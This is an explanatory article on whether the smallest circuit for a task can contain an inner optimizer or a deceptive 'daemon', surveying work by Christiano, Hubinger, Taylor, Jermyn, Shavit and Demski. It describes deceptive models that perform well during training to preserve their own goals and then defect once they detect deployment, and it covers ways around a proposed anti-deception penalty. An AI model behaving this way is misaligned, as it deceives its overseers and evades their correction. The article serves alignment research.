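# Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an inner optimizer

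## What is being asked?

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates that turns input bits into output bits. In a short, informal post called *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be an optimizer with a goal of its own. Modern AI systems are produced by a training process that searches a huge space of candidates for one that scores well, and the winner may score well for reasons nobody had in mind. Christiano wanted to know whether searching for the circuit with the fewest gates avoids this problem, and he suspected that it does. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor, argued the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), because a small circuit may do best by learning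 while it runs, and what it learns may not be safe.

### Circuits and tasks

A gate takes one or two bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. Wires run from the circuit's inputs to gates, from gates to further gates, and on to the outputs, never backward. A circuit therefore has no loops and no memory, and each gate computes once per run. The size of a circuit is the number of gates in it, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

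For example, one circuit adds two one-bit numbers, a and b. The answer is 0, 1 or 2, so the circuit has two output bits, a carry and a sum. One gate computes a AND b, which gives the carry. Another computes a OR b. A NOT gate flips the carry, and a last AND gate combines the flipped carry with the output of the OR gate. This gives the sum, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The circuit has four gates, so its size is 4. Its longest path runs through the first AND, the NOT and the last AND, so its depth is 3.

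What it means for a circuit to "solve a problem" is less obvious. A reader asked Christiano which circuits were in the running, and he replied in the comments with a definition. Fix a distribution D over input strings of n bits, which settles how often each input comes up. Fix also a reward function R, which takes an input together with an output of m bits and returns a number between −1 and 1. The problem is then the set of circuits C whose expected reward is at least zero:

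E[R(x, C(x))] ≥ 0, where x follows the distribution D.

The minimal circuit is the one in this set with the fewest gates, or any of those tied for the fewest. A task consists of D, R and the level that the expected reward must reach. Setting that level to zero loses no generality, because a required average of t can be expressed by replacing R with (R − t)/2, which still lies between −1 and 1.

In the adding example, let the four possible inputs be equally likely, and let R be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A circuit averages zero if it gets two of the four inputs right. It can do this with no gates, by connecting a directly to the carry output and b to the sum output, which gives the right answer whenever a is 0. An average of 1/2 requires three right answers, and two gates are enough: an AND for the carry and an OR for the sum, which fail only on 1 + 1. Only an average of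 1 requires the full four-gate circuit. So "the smallest circuit for addition" is undefined until we specify how much error is acceptable, and a small change in that amount can change the whole design.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a harder test case. The input is a random whole number below some enormous limit, and the reward is 1 for the smallest prime above it and −1 for anything else. This task is useful because nothing in it refers to the outside world, yet finding the next prime looks very much like a search problem.

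Under this definition, a circuit can do anything on inputs outside the support of D (the inputs that can occur under it) without losing reward. The definition also allows the smallest circuit to produce an output that would be catastrophic for people, if R gives that output a good score. Christiano accepted this, and said that excluding such outputs would require an assumption about R and D that is very hard to state.

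### Optimizers, daemons and deception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Good results alone are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because it does no searching. A person searched through possible designs earlier.

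Training is a search of this kind, so it is also an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. If the system it finds is an optimizer too, they call it a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". "Inner optimizer" is a plainer term for the same thing. They apply the term to the network as a whole and warn against picturing a small agent inside it. For circuits, it makes sense to use the term more broadly, since a large circuit might use a search as one component among many, and a component with the wrong goal could also do damage.

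An inner optimizer is defined by its internal structure, even though that structure is hard to inspect. Hubinger explained why in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Two models can behave identically throughout training, one by searching for ways to meet an objective and the other by following a bundle of heuristics, and then behave quite differently on new inputs. A definition based on behaviour cannot distinguish them beforehand. This reason applies especially to minimal circuits, because the number of gates is also a property of internal structure.

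A lookup table, which stores an answer for each input and computes nothing else, is the clearest case of a system that is not an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues state that such a model will never be a mesa-optimizer, but they find it more plausible that the shortest program for a task is one. Every task with inputs of a fixed length has a lookup table, but with 300 input bits the table could need 2^300 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most systems of interest lie somewhere between a table and a textbook search algorithm, where it is less clear whether the definition applies. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer". Christiano listed "understanding what we are talking about" first among the difficulties of his question.

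He himself used the word "daemon", which comes from Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its classic example is natural selection, which optimized DNA so long and so hard that in one case the DNA came to specify a brain that does its own planning. The goals of these brains at first correlated well with reproductive fitness but later drifted away from it, so LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* describes humans as the daemons of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word because this origin makes learned optimizers sound too much like people.

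In *Open question*, a daemon is a "consequentialist", meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences. It happens to have a motive for predicting well, perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. In other conditions it may lose that motive and issue "predictions" that serve its own ends at the user's expense. Christiano allowed that the motive might be instrumental or merely incidental, and later discussion distinguished these cases as downstream and upstream daemons.

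A system is deceptive when it performs well under selection as a means to some other goal, which it pursues elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There will be five runs, and the designers can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. It does better by its own objective if it goes to A in the first two runs, because it then keeps that objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

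Such a plan makes sense only if the system's objective extends beyond the current round of training, the system has some model of what the selection is for, and it expects the selection pressure to end. A minimal circuit could still have a motive to deceive, even though the selection process accepts or rejects it whole and nobody retrains it. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, the threat can be that the selection process never picks the system, and that threat ends as soon as the system exists. But a circuit carries no memory from one run to the next, so a deceptive one would have to judge from a single input whether its selection depended on that input.

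### Why Christiano asked

*Open question* starts with the ordinary method of finding an algorithm that made good predictions in the past and using it to predict the future. Christiano was "pretty convinced" that this method goes wrong in one idealised form, Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives the most weight to the shortest. No computer can carry it out, because it sets no limit on how long a program may run. Christiano attributed the problem to this unlimited running time, or "too much compute".

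*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes how selection for short programs could end in a daemon. Very short programs can describe very powerful optimizers, which have simple objectives and search using all the computation available. For a complex enough task, the shortest program that succeeds is probably one of these. Many such optimizers would benefit from being selected, for instance because they could defect later, so they will perform well in training. Most objectives, especially simple ones, are not what the designers wanted. Each step is a judgment of plausibility, so the argument is far from a proof, and Hubinger notes that it does not carry over directly to actual machine learning systems. To illustrate the first step, suppose the task is to find a way through one long, complicated maze. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn. Hubinger and colleagues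 observe that selection for short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver, even though training included only one maze.

All this assumes that using more computation carries no penalty. Christiano suspected that daemons stop being a problem if one selects only for computational efficiency, because a daemon uses computation to decide whether to perform well, and a more efficient system would simply perform well. He stated the conjecture for Boolean circuits, and as an example asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy could be a daemon.

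He did not think the answer had much direct importance. Almost every realistic learning procedure, he wrote, has a strong built-in preference for simplicity, as when a neural network uses the same weights in many places, so a result about pure efficiency would not describe it. He thought the question was worth asking because it is deeply similar to problems that do matter, and because people have an unusually strong intuition about it. Working it out should produce concepts that are useful elsewhere. A proof that minimal circuits cannot be daemons would serve that purpose, and a demonstration that they *can* be would be "even more interesting". Short of either, someone might state the general reasons for fearing daemons clearly enough to show that they do not apply to minimal circuits. This would remove the known cause for concern without proving that the circuits are free of daemons.

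### Small, shallow, short and fast

Christiano's post moves from the "fastest way" to solve a problem to the "smallest boolean circuit" within a few lines, and much of the later debate also switches between the two, though they are different. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) separates four measures by imagining a neural network rewritten as a Turing machine or as a circuit. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program, and it can be measured by the number of states needed to describe it or the number of steps it runs before stopping. A circuit can be measured by its number of gates or its depth. A preference for low values of any of these measures is called a prior. A simplicity prior favors short descriptions, and a circuit prior favors few gates. "Speed prior" usually means a preference for short running time and short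 description together.

The single maze shows how far the measures can diverge. The last column of the table supposes that no other maze ever occurs.

| Measure | What counts | What is free | Cheapest way through one long maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Symbols in the program | Running time | A general path-finding search |
| Running time | Steps taken, on average or at worst | Length of the program | A stored list of turns |
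| Circuit size | All gates | Their arrangement | Outputs fixed to the right turns, with hardly a gate |
| Circuit depth | Gates on the longest path | Any number of gates side by side | The same fixed outputs |

Even tiny circuits can have the same size but different depths. Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes seven AND gates. If the gates form a chain, with each adding one more bit to the check, the depth is 7. If four gates feed two and those two feed one, the depth is only 3, but the size is still 7. Depth corresponds to the time a circuit needs when all its parts work in parallel, and size corresponds to the total work.

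A lookup table is shallow but large. Hubinger remarks in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time yields a table that memorises everything. A commenter objected that a depth penalty does not always favour the table, because finding an entry among N takes a depth that grows with the logarithm of N, while a function such as "return the last bit of the input" has a small constant depth however long the input is. Hubinger answered that he was assuming deeper functions than that, which he thought a mild assumption for any realistic task.

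Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had the same confusion in a discussion with Hubinger under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Shah pointed out that a giant table can be very fast. Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit must limit its width as well as its depth, which rules out a giant table. Shah then described a machine that works through the gates of a circuit one at a time, so its running time is proportional to the number of gates, and inferred that small and fast are roughly equivalent. He later withdrew the inference. Such a machine exists, but it is not typical, and by most measures of speed the smallest circuit and the fastest program will differ.

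The relation between circuit size and program length matters most for Christiano's question. A programmer can write "repeat this step a million times" in one line, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs a million copies of the step, each of which adds gates. Limiting a circuit's size therefore limits its computation, which is why the smallest circuit looked like a promising way to avoid daemons. But limiting size also limits the length of the circuit's description. A circuit can be described by listing its gates in order, with each gate's type and the wires that feed it. With s gates and n inputs, this takes roughly 2s·log₂(s + n) bits, plus the bits needed to identify the output wires. Hubinger accordingly calls the number of gates "a type of description length" in *Musings on the Speed Prior*.

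He concludes from this that running time alone cannot define a probability distribution over programs, while circuit size can define one over circuits. Infinitely many programs finish within a hundred steps, since a program can carry any amount of code that never runs, but only finitely many circuits with given inputs and outputs have a hundred gates. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) constructs such a circuit prior. It then replaces the full prior, an infinite sum over circuits, with a prediction from the smallest circuit consistent with the training data, and derives upper and lower bounds on the number of errors to expect from this shortcut. That smallest circuit is Christiano's minimal circuit, used as a predictor.

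Choosing the smallest circuit is therefore a compromise between selecting for efficiency and selecting for simplicity, since a low gate count favors both. The original worry came from the preference for simplicity. Hubinger wrote in 2022 that he had no clear reason to think the compromise falls in the right place to prevent deception, and no strong reason to think it does not. He also groups circuit size and depth with Turing-machine time as speed priors. A reader complained that this is nonstandard and blurs circuits with programs. The complaint seems fair, because a result about one of the four measures needs a separate argument before it can be applied to another.

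### Three questions in one

Even if size is measured by gate count, it is still unclear what a minimal circuit is supposed to be free of. The broadest version of the question is whether it can contain any search. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that a circuit of minimal size or minimal depth for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. This covers harmless optimizers as well as dangerous ones, so the conjecture is false if the smallest circuit for the next-prime task tries out candidates and keeps the best, even though that circuit would be harmless.

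A narrower question is whether the search can have a goal that nobody intended. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes a model that learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the model may go to the exit or to the arrow, and nothing in its earlier behaviour shows which. In the terms of Christiano's definition, the two goals earn the same reward on every input in the support of D, so the reward function cannot distinguish them. The smallest circuit will have whichever goal takes fewer gates to build in, and there is no obvious reason why that should be the intended one.

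The narrowest version of the question is whether a minimal circuit can be deceptive, meaning that it performs well only in order to be selected. Christiano's intuition is strongest here, because reasoning about whether to cooperate looks like a waste of gates. Going to the arrow requires no such reasoning, so a circuit can have the wrong goal without wasting any gates.

A deceptive circuit has an unintended goal, and a circuit that pursues an unintended goal in the technical sense contains a search. So a proof that minimal circuits never search would answer all three questions. An example of a minimal circuit that does search would answer only the broadest question, because that circuit might be benign.

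The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Christiano's "daemon" covers both the deceptive circuit and the one whose wrong goal happens to produce good answers. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* quotes his conjecture that the fastest way to solve a problem involves no daemons, but replaces "daemons" with "[deception]". It then uses "deceptive" more broadly than the robot example would suggest, for any model that generalizes so badly that it produces a malign failure. A model can fail this way without planning to get selected. Hubinger says the circuit in his own argument is in a sense trying to do the right thing, and the harm comes from a policy it finds and runs along the way. One can accept that argument and still believe, as Christiano does, that no minimal circuit ever performs well just to be selected.

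## Why might the smallest circuit have no room for an inner optimizer?

Suppose a circuit predicts well only because one part of it, a daemon, works out on every run that good predictions are the way to stay in use. This reasoning takes gates, and on the task's inputs it always reaches the same conclusion. In *Open question*, Christiano argues that a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and start from the conclusion. If the daemon reasons at length about "Should I predict well?", the smaller circuit would have the answer "yes" built in. It would predict just as well with fewer gates, so the circuit with the daemon was not minimal. Removing the reasoning also removes the danger, because the circuit can no longer decide against predicting well.

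*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of this literature, compares an employee who simply does what the boss asks with one who does the same work but also thinks about how doing it well might impress the boss's own boss and lead to taking over the boss's job. The second employee does more thinking for the same work. The survey turns this intuition into a conjecture that a program that reaches a given level of performance with minimal running time, circuit size or circuit depth is not deceptive, provided that the tasks do not themselves require deception. Poker is presumably an exception, because even the smallest circuit that plays it well would bluff.

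The deletion argument works only if the daemon reasons about whether to give good answers, that reasoning occupies gates that do nothing else, and it reaches the same conclusion on every input in the support. Christiano meant to cover daemons that are only "incidentally" motivated to perform well, but a system that happens to value good answers never has to work out whether to give them. The smaller circuit only has to exist, so the argument can work even if the daemon's circuit is cryptographically obfuscated and nobody can find the smaller one.

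### The useful work inside a daemon

In another version of Christiano's intuition, a daemon has to do some real work to solve the problem, whatever its goals are, and a smaller circuit embedded in the daemon does that work. He links to a post that explores this idea, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Taylor imagines an agent A that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. A can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization B and ask B for a design. B might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve B's values. Taylor found it odd that A would learn more by thinking about someone who thinks about rockets than by thinking about rockets itself. Because A runs the simulation, it can in principle learn everything that B knows. If it does, it should ignore B's advice and pick the best design itself,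 and B has no way to manipulate it.

Taylor's toy model shows what happens when A cannot see what B knows. It uses a hash function, which scrambles strings so thoroughly that the only practical way to get a particular kind of result is to try one string after another. A rocket design is a string that works if its hash starts with 100 zeros and is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. Finding a working design takes about 2^100 attempts. B knows a harmless working design and a treacherous working one, while A knows neither. B sends the treacherous design. A checks the zeros and accepts it, because A prefers a treacherous rocket that works to no working rocket.

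Christiano called the minimal circuit an easy version of this problem. A needs a method for getting the knowledge out of B, whereas the smallest circuit is by definition the best result any method could produce. In the rocket example, the smallest circuit that outputs a working design has the design built in and uses no gates, so it contains no B. It may still output the treacherous design, because if the reward depends only on whether the rocket works, both designs need zero gates and minimality favors neither.

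Christiano has also made the general point that if the penalty is on circuit size, a model might as well build in everything that does not depend on the particular input. A program, by contrast, can be kept short by starting from a brief statement of the laws of physics and deriving a long, practical approximation from it. This derivation gives a reasoner with its own goals something useful to do. A circuit can have the approximation built in, so deriving it would waste gates.

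Taylor later qualified the original argument in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, writing that it probably holds in some cases but not in general. Taylor pictures an agent as a tree of goals and subgoals, with a chance at each level that a subgoal becomes corrupted. An efficient agent of this kind would contain daemons and use some of its resources to keep them in check. If every level used 10% more resources for security and these increases compounded, ten levels would multiply the total by about 2.6, so thorough protection could take a lot of resources.

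### Gates that never change

Part of the deletion argument has a short proof. Assume wires fixed at 0 or 1 don't add to the circuit's size. Then in a minimal circuit, no gate has the same value on every input in the support.

Suppose some gate outputs 1 on every input in the support of the input distribution. We can remove it and connect everything it fed to a wire fixed at 1. On those inputs, the remaining gates receive the same bits as before, so the outputs and the expected reward are unchanged. The new circuit has one gate fewer, so the old one was not minimal. The same argument works for a gate that always outputs 0. If fixed wires must themselves be built from gates, three gates are enough to make a 0 and a 1 from any input bit, so a minimal circuit has at most three constant gates.

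Duplicate gates can also be removed. If two gates give the same output on every input in the support, the earlier one can replace the later one. A gate whose output always equals an input bit can be replaced by a wire from that bit.

Now take a circuit that behaves well only while it is being tested. One gate outputs t, which is 1 if the input looks like a test. Other parts compute a good output g and a harmful output b, and the circuit returns

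(t AND g) OR ((NOT t) AND b).

Every input in the support is a test, so t is always 1 there and its gate can be removed. NOT t and (NOT t) AND b are always 0 there, so their gates can be removed too. What remains of the formula always agrees with g. The parts that computed b no longer affect the output, so they can also be removed. Only the gates that compute g are left, and they produce the good output on every input, whether or not it is a test.

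The proof extends to gates that almost never change. Suppose a minimal circuit beats the required average reward by a margin s, and one of its gates takes its rarer value with probability p. Fixing that gate at its more common value changes the output on at most a fraction p of the inputs. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the average falls by at most 2p. If p were s/2 or less, the altered circuit would still reach the required level with one gate fewer. So every gate in the circuit takes each of its values with probability above s/2. With a margin of 0.02, each gate must take each value in more than 1% of runs. But a margin that large isn't guaranteed, and with no margin a gate may take its rarer value as little as once in a billion runs.

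This reasoning applies to safeguards as well as threats. Suppose a circuit includes an alarm that blocks catastrophic outputs but never goes off on the support. The alarm is then a constant gate, so the smallest circuit does not have it. The same is true of any part of Taylor's immune system that guards against something the task's inputs never cause.

The result also depends on measuring a circuit's size by its number of gates. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, describes a circuit of depth 10 in which a calculation of depth 9 always produces the same value and feeds straight into the output. Removing that calculation would not make the circuit shallower, so a penalty on depth gives no reason to remove it. A circuit of minimal depth can therefore contain a constant check that would be ruled out in a circuit of minimal size.

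### Three very small circuits

An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Count it as a single gate, and suppose that a circuit has to compute x1 XOR x2 without error. It also receives a third bit, x3, which is 0 on every input in the support. One circuit that does the job is

(x1 XOR x2) XOR x3.

The two-gate circuit is right whenever x3 is 0 and wrong whenever x3 is 1. If x3 = 1 signals that testing is over, the circuit is a simple model of a system that behaves well during testing and turns treacherous afterward. Neither gate is constant, but on the support, where x3 is always 0, the outer gate always agrees with the inner one and is therefore a duplicate. Removing the outer gate leaves x1 XOR x2, which is right for both values of x3. One gate is also the minimum, because a bare wire or a fixed output is wrong half the time if the four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally likely.

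Suppose instead that the intended function is x1 XOR x3, and that x3 is still always 0 on the support. The answer on those inputs always equals x1, so the smallest circuit is a wire from x1 to the output. The wire has no gates and therefore contains no optimizer, but it gives the wrong answer whenever x3 is 1. Minimizing the earlier circuit removed its treachery, but here minimization removes the dependence on x3, which the designers needed.

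Jermyn describes the same effect in a physics simulator. If only some pairs of particles interact in the training data, a preference for speed produces a simulator that computes only those interactions and fails when other particles meet. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger considers spheres bouncing in a box, where most collisions in training are between near neighbours, and suggests that the smallest circuit should at least handle collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood. So the smallest circuit can generalize to some extent, but it need not cover cases outside the support.

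For the last example, take two input bits that are never both 1. The circuit should output 1 if either bit is 1. A single OR gate does this, and so does a single XOR gate, since the two differ only when both bits are 1. Both circuits are minimal, but XOR gives the wrong output on the one input that never comes up in testing. XOR can also be built from the four gates of the adding example, as (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2). That version has a separate check for the unseen input. The check is constant on the support, and deleting it leaves the OR. In the single XOR gate, one gate does both the check and the useful work, so nothing can be deleted.

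The tie depends on which gates are allowed. With only AND, OR and NOT, XOR would take more gates, and OR would be the only smallest circuit. Still, the example shows that the deletion argument can rule out a check that has its own gates, but not one that shares its gates with useful work.

### Penalising gates that rarely switch

Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors* (2022) proposes a preference against circuits with unused parts. Its premise is that a deceptive model needs something to specify when and how it will defect, and that this part stays inactive throughout training. The method records every gate's output on the training inputs and penalises circuits in which some gate's output hardly ever changes.

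Jermyn's first version favoured gates that output 0 and 1 equally often, which penalises sensible designs. If the training pictures show many more cats than dogs, a separate part for recognising dogs will rarely be active, and the penalty will push the model to merge it with something else. Jermyn therefore preferred a milder rule, under which each gate must output 0 at least q times and 1 at least q times over the training examples. The number q stays fixed as the training set grows. A larger q excludes more parts that are rarely active in training, but a part for recognising dogs is still allowed if there are enough pictures of dogs.

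A minimal circuit already obeys a weak form of Jermyn's rule, since each of its gates takes both values somewhere on the support. The full rule requires each value to appear more than once, and it can be added to any other preference among circuits.

Jermyn himself raised the main objection, that the check for deployment can happen at different places in the circuit. Suppose the model is an interpreter laid out as a row of identical units, each executing one line of a program. If the program has a loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others, the line that checks for deployment falls on different units for different inputs. Every gate in the row takes both values often enough, because each unit executes many different lines over the course of training. The answer to the check is always "no", but no single gate always outputs "no". This can happen without the model hiding anything on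 purpose.

A commenter found a cruder way around the version that calls for equal frequencies. The method adds a mirror image of the whole network, in which every part does the opposite of the original, then chooses at random which copy to run forward and discards the other copy's output. Every part is then active exactly half the time, whatever the network computes. Jermyn accepted the construction but was less worried by it because it doubles the size of the circuit, so a penalty on size would rule it out. He thought subtler versions might need only a few extra gates, and concluded that his rule provides just "a few bits" of pressure against deception.

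The interpreter is harder to dismiss as an exception, because a minimal circuit might contain something like one to save gates. Suppose each input consists of up to ten problems, in any mix of type A and type B. A circuit could have twenty specialised parts, ten for each type, or it could have ten parts that each handle either type, plus some gates to direct the problems to them. If the two types share many steps, the ten flexible parts take fewer gates, and what a given gate does then depends on the input.

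Such a circuit must also be large enough for its hardest inputs, so some of its parts are idle on easier ones. According to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, Paul Colognese noticed the equivalent problem with running time. A penalty on the maximum number of steps leaves room for misbehaviour on every input that needs fewer steps, so he preferred a penalty on the average. The number of gates is like a maximum, since it includes every gate whether or not a given input needs it. A check for deployment could run in the idle parts while adding very few gates.

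Another commenter doubted that deception needs any unused machinery. A model that has learned to add single digits in ascending order may correctly answer 10 + 2, a new kind of input, using exactly the same algorithm it used in training. A harmful action could likewise result from applying a familiar procedure to an unfamiliar input. Jermyn replied that there can be no deception without hidden behaviour, "suitably defined". That may be right, but behaviour can be hidden without any gate being idle, and his rule and the deletion argument can find only idle gates.

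### Comparing honest and deceptive optimizers

So far we have compared a circuit that has a treacherous part with the same circuit without it. Yonadav Shavit compared whole designs in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, counting each program's length and running time. All the designs contain the same search procedure and the same knowledge of the world outside training, but they differ in where the search's objective comes from.

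| Design | What it stores besides the shared parts | What it does in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A routine that identifies a good stand-in for the training objective | Applies the routine, then searches for the best action |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible objective | Works out that it must pass training, works out what training rewards, then searches |
| Fast deceptive | The honest routine, the simplest objective and a test for deployment | Runs the test, then proceeds like the honest design |

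The deceptive program could detect deployment by checking, for instance, whether its input contains the factors of a published number so large that nobody could have put them in the training data. The fast deceptive design is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so no mixture of penalties on length and running time favours it. Shavit concludes that a preference for short and fast programs will not produce this kind of deception, though it might arise in other ways.

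The simple deceptive design is a closer competitor. Its program is shorter because it stores a very simple objective, but it takes longer to run. An example from the discussion under the post is a customer-service chatbot. The honest chatbot aims to do what people seem to want, sees that they want cordial service and provides it. A chatbot that aims to make paperclips must first notice that it cannot make many now, realise that it might later, and infer that it should please its overseers until then. It must then also see that people want cordial service, and it repeats all these steps in every conversation.

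Which design wins depends on how heavily running time is weighed against length. Shavit's intuition is that storing a useful fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it, because a search also has to consider several wrong candidates. As evidence, he says that chess programs need an exponential increase in computing power to match a few years of improvement in human-written heuristics. He calls the intuition vague and asks others to test it. If it is right, a training schedule that keeps thinking time short should favour the honest design.

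The honest design is "honest" only in a narrow sense. It pursues a stand-in that matches the training objective on the training inputs but may fail on others, like the maze-solver that heads for the green arrow. Shavit says his argument does not rule out such failures. One critic objected that the comparison assumes a general search procedure that can take any goal, which nobody knows how to train. Shavit answered that tangled goals would strengthen the argument, because an objective made of many built-in heuristics takes more space.

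Another objection was that a very capable optimizer could work out what training rewards almost instantly. Shavit answered that the honest design could then do the same, and save the space its routine would take up. This seems right, since both designs can use any shortcut for identifying the training objective, and only the deceptive one needs a reason to use it.

Hubinger had answered the general form of the argument earlier in 2022, in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He observed that a deceptive model with memory can store a copy of the training objective and look it up when needed, which removes most of the extra time. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether the honest model's gain in speed outweighs its extra length, and he noted that the comparison leaves out the possibility that a model might run its own search over algorithms.

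How much the stored copy helps depends on where it is. If it is part of the program, it counts toward the length, and the deceptive model now stores two objectives instead of one. The honest model is still shorter and faster, but only by the length of a very simple objective and the time of one lookup. If the model writes the copy into a memory that lasts from one run to the next, the copy adds nothing to the program's length, and the computation needed to work it out is spread over all later runs. Shavit accepts that a penalty on running time may then have no effect.

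A Boolean circuit has no such memory, so the copy of the training objective would have to be built in. The only deceptive part would then be the decision to follow that copy for now. If that decision comes out the same way on the whole support and has its own gates, a minimal circuit does not contain it, and the remaining circuit follows the training objective on every input. Hubinger's reply is therefore strong for models with memory but weaker for minimal circuits, where it succeeds only if the decision shares its gates with something useful.

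### Trading search time for stored bits

In 2018, two months after Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski tried to extend its intuition from circuits to programs. The speed prior in Demski's *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* gives a program of length L bits that runs for T steps a weight proportional to

2^−(L + log₂ T), which equals 2^−L / T.

Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit of length.

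Suppose the solution to a problem is a string of k bits. Including it in a program adds k bits to the program's length. A program that finds it by brute force tries up to 2^k candidates, and the penalty for 2^k steps is also k bits, so brute-force search has no advantage. Demski then assumes that the only way to search more cleverly is to use built-in advice, and that each bit of advice halves the search. If the advice has length a, the penalty is a for length and k − a for time, which again totals k. For a 40-bit solution, 15 bits of advice leave 2^25 candidates, so the total penalty is 15 + 25 = 40 bits. A daemon that solves the problem by intelligent search is then at most as probable as the bare solution. Demski called the argument "very fake" and hoped it might inspire real mathematics.

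A commenter refuted the assumption about advice using systems of linear equations in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Take x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + y + z = 0. Adding the first equation to the last cancels x and y and leaves z = 1, so y = 0 and x = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, solves n equations in n unknowns in roughly n³ steps, and the program for it has the same length for every n. With 1,000 unknowns, brute force adds 1,000 bits for time, and a stored solution adds 1,000 bits for length. Gaussian elimination adds about 30 bits for its billion steps, plus the fixed length of the program. If the program can read the equations without their counting toward the total, its total is much smaller than that of either alternative.

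The Gaussian elimination example shows that a short method can save far more time than its length would suggest. A capable reasoner might do the same, but the example does not show that the speed prior favours daemons, because Gaussian elimination is not a daemon. The commenter thought Demski's assumption more plausible for problems that have no known fast method. But if all intelligence were like that, building an intelligent system would take an enormous search and advanced AI would be very far off, which is harder to believe given the progress since 2018.

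Demski suggested that people search cleverly because evolution stored a great deal of advice in their genes. A critic put the genome at about 4 billion bits and the total number of steps humanity has ever computed at around 10^36, which adds only 120 bits. Yet people have written far more meaningful text than that budget could account for. The reply was that evolution's advice may be a short program for learning, and that a short program can produce a great deal of improbable output. This is consistent with the idea that genes contain advice, but not with the assumption that a bit of advice only halves the search. Demski also doubted this assumption. He wrote that the worst case for daemons would be that some kinds of intelligence do not look like search and nobody knows what all of them are. A commenter thought this was the most likely case.

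Demski's formula also weakens Shavit's comparison. If a deceptive program spends as long reasoning about how to pass training as it does on the task, its running time doubles, which this speed prior penalizes by only one bit. The prior then favors the deceptive program if its objective is more than one bit shorter than the honest routine. Shavit's conclusion therefore requires a much larger penalty for running time.

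Circuit size strongly penalizes long computations. A computation of a billion steps needs roughly a billion gates, whereas the speed prior penalizes it by about 30 bits. A fixed solution adds no gates, however long it is. For a single system of equations, the smallest circuit therefore has the solution built in instead of computing it. If the equations are part of the input, the solution changes from run to run, so the circuit has to contain some way of finding it.

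## Can the task itself put an unwanted goal into the smallest circuit?

The deletion argument assumes that a daemon's goal is an addition to machinery that would do the task just as well without it. Commenters under *Open question* proposed tasks that don't fit this assumption. In some, pursuing the wrong goal takes fewer gates than pursuing the right one. In others, the task is to predict someone who already has goals.

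### Subgoals that take fewer gates than the goal

Christiano had blamed the daemons in Solomonoff induction on too much computation. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, replied that in human evolution the problem was too little. A human whose only goal was to "maximize inclusive fitness" (roughly, to leave as many copies of one's genes as possible, including through relatives) would lack the computing power to work out what to do. So evolution gave people goals that were steps toward fitness in the ancestral environment, such as eating tasty food and making friends and allies.

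Dai then asked about the smallest circuit that does as well as humans at maximizing fitness in some range of environments. That circuit would save gates by pursuing useful subgoals directly instead of deriving them from fitness on every run. In other environments it would keep pursuing them even where they no longer served fitness, which would make it a daemon.

An invented example shows where the saving comes from. A circuit receives descriptions of eight dishes and must pick the most nourishing. Computing how nourishing a dish is takes 500 gates, but its sweetness is already in the description as a number. Finding the largest of eight numbers takes 300 gates. If the sweetest dish is also the most nourishing on every input in the support, a circuit that seeks sweetness can do the task with 300 gates, while one that seeks nourishment needs 4,300. Both circuits compare the options and choose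 the best by some measure, so both are very simple optimizers. They choose differently on inputs outside the support where artificial sweetener makes a less nourishing dish the sweetest.

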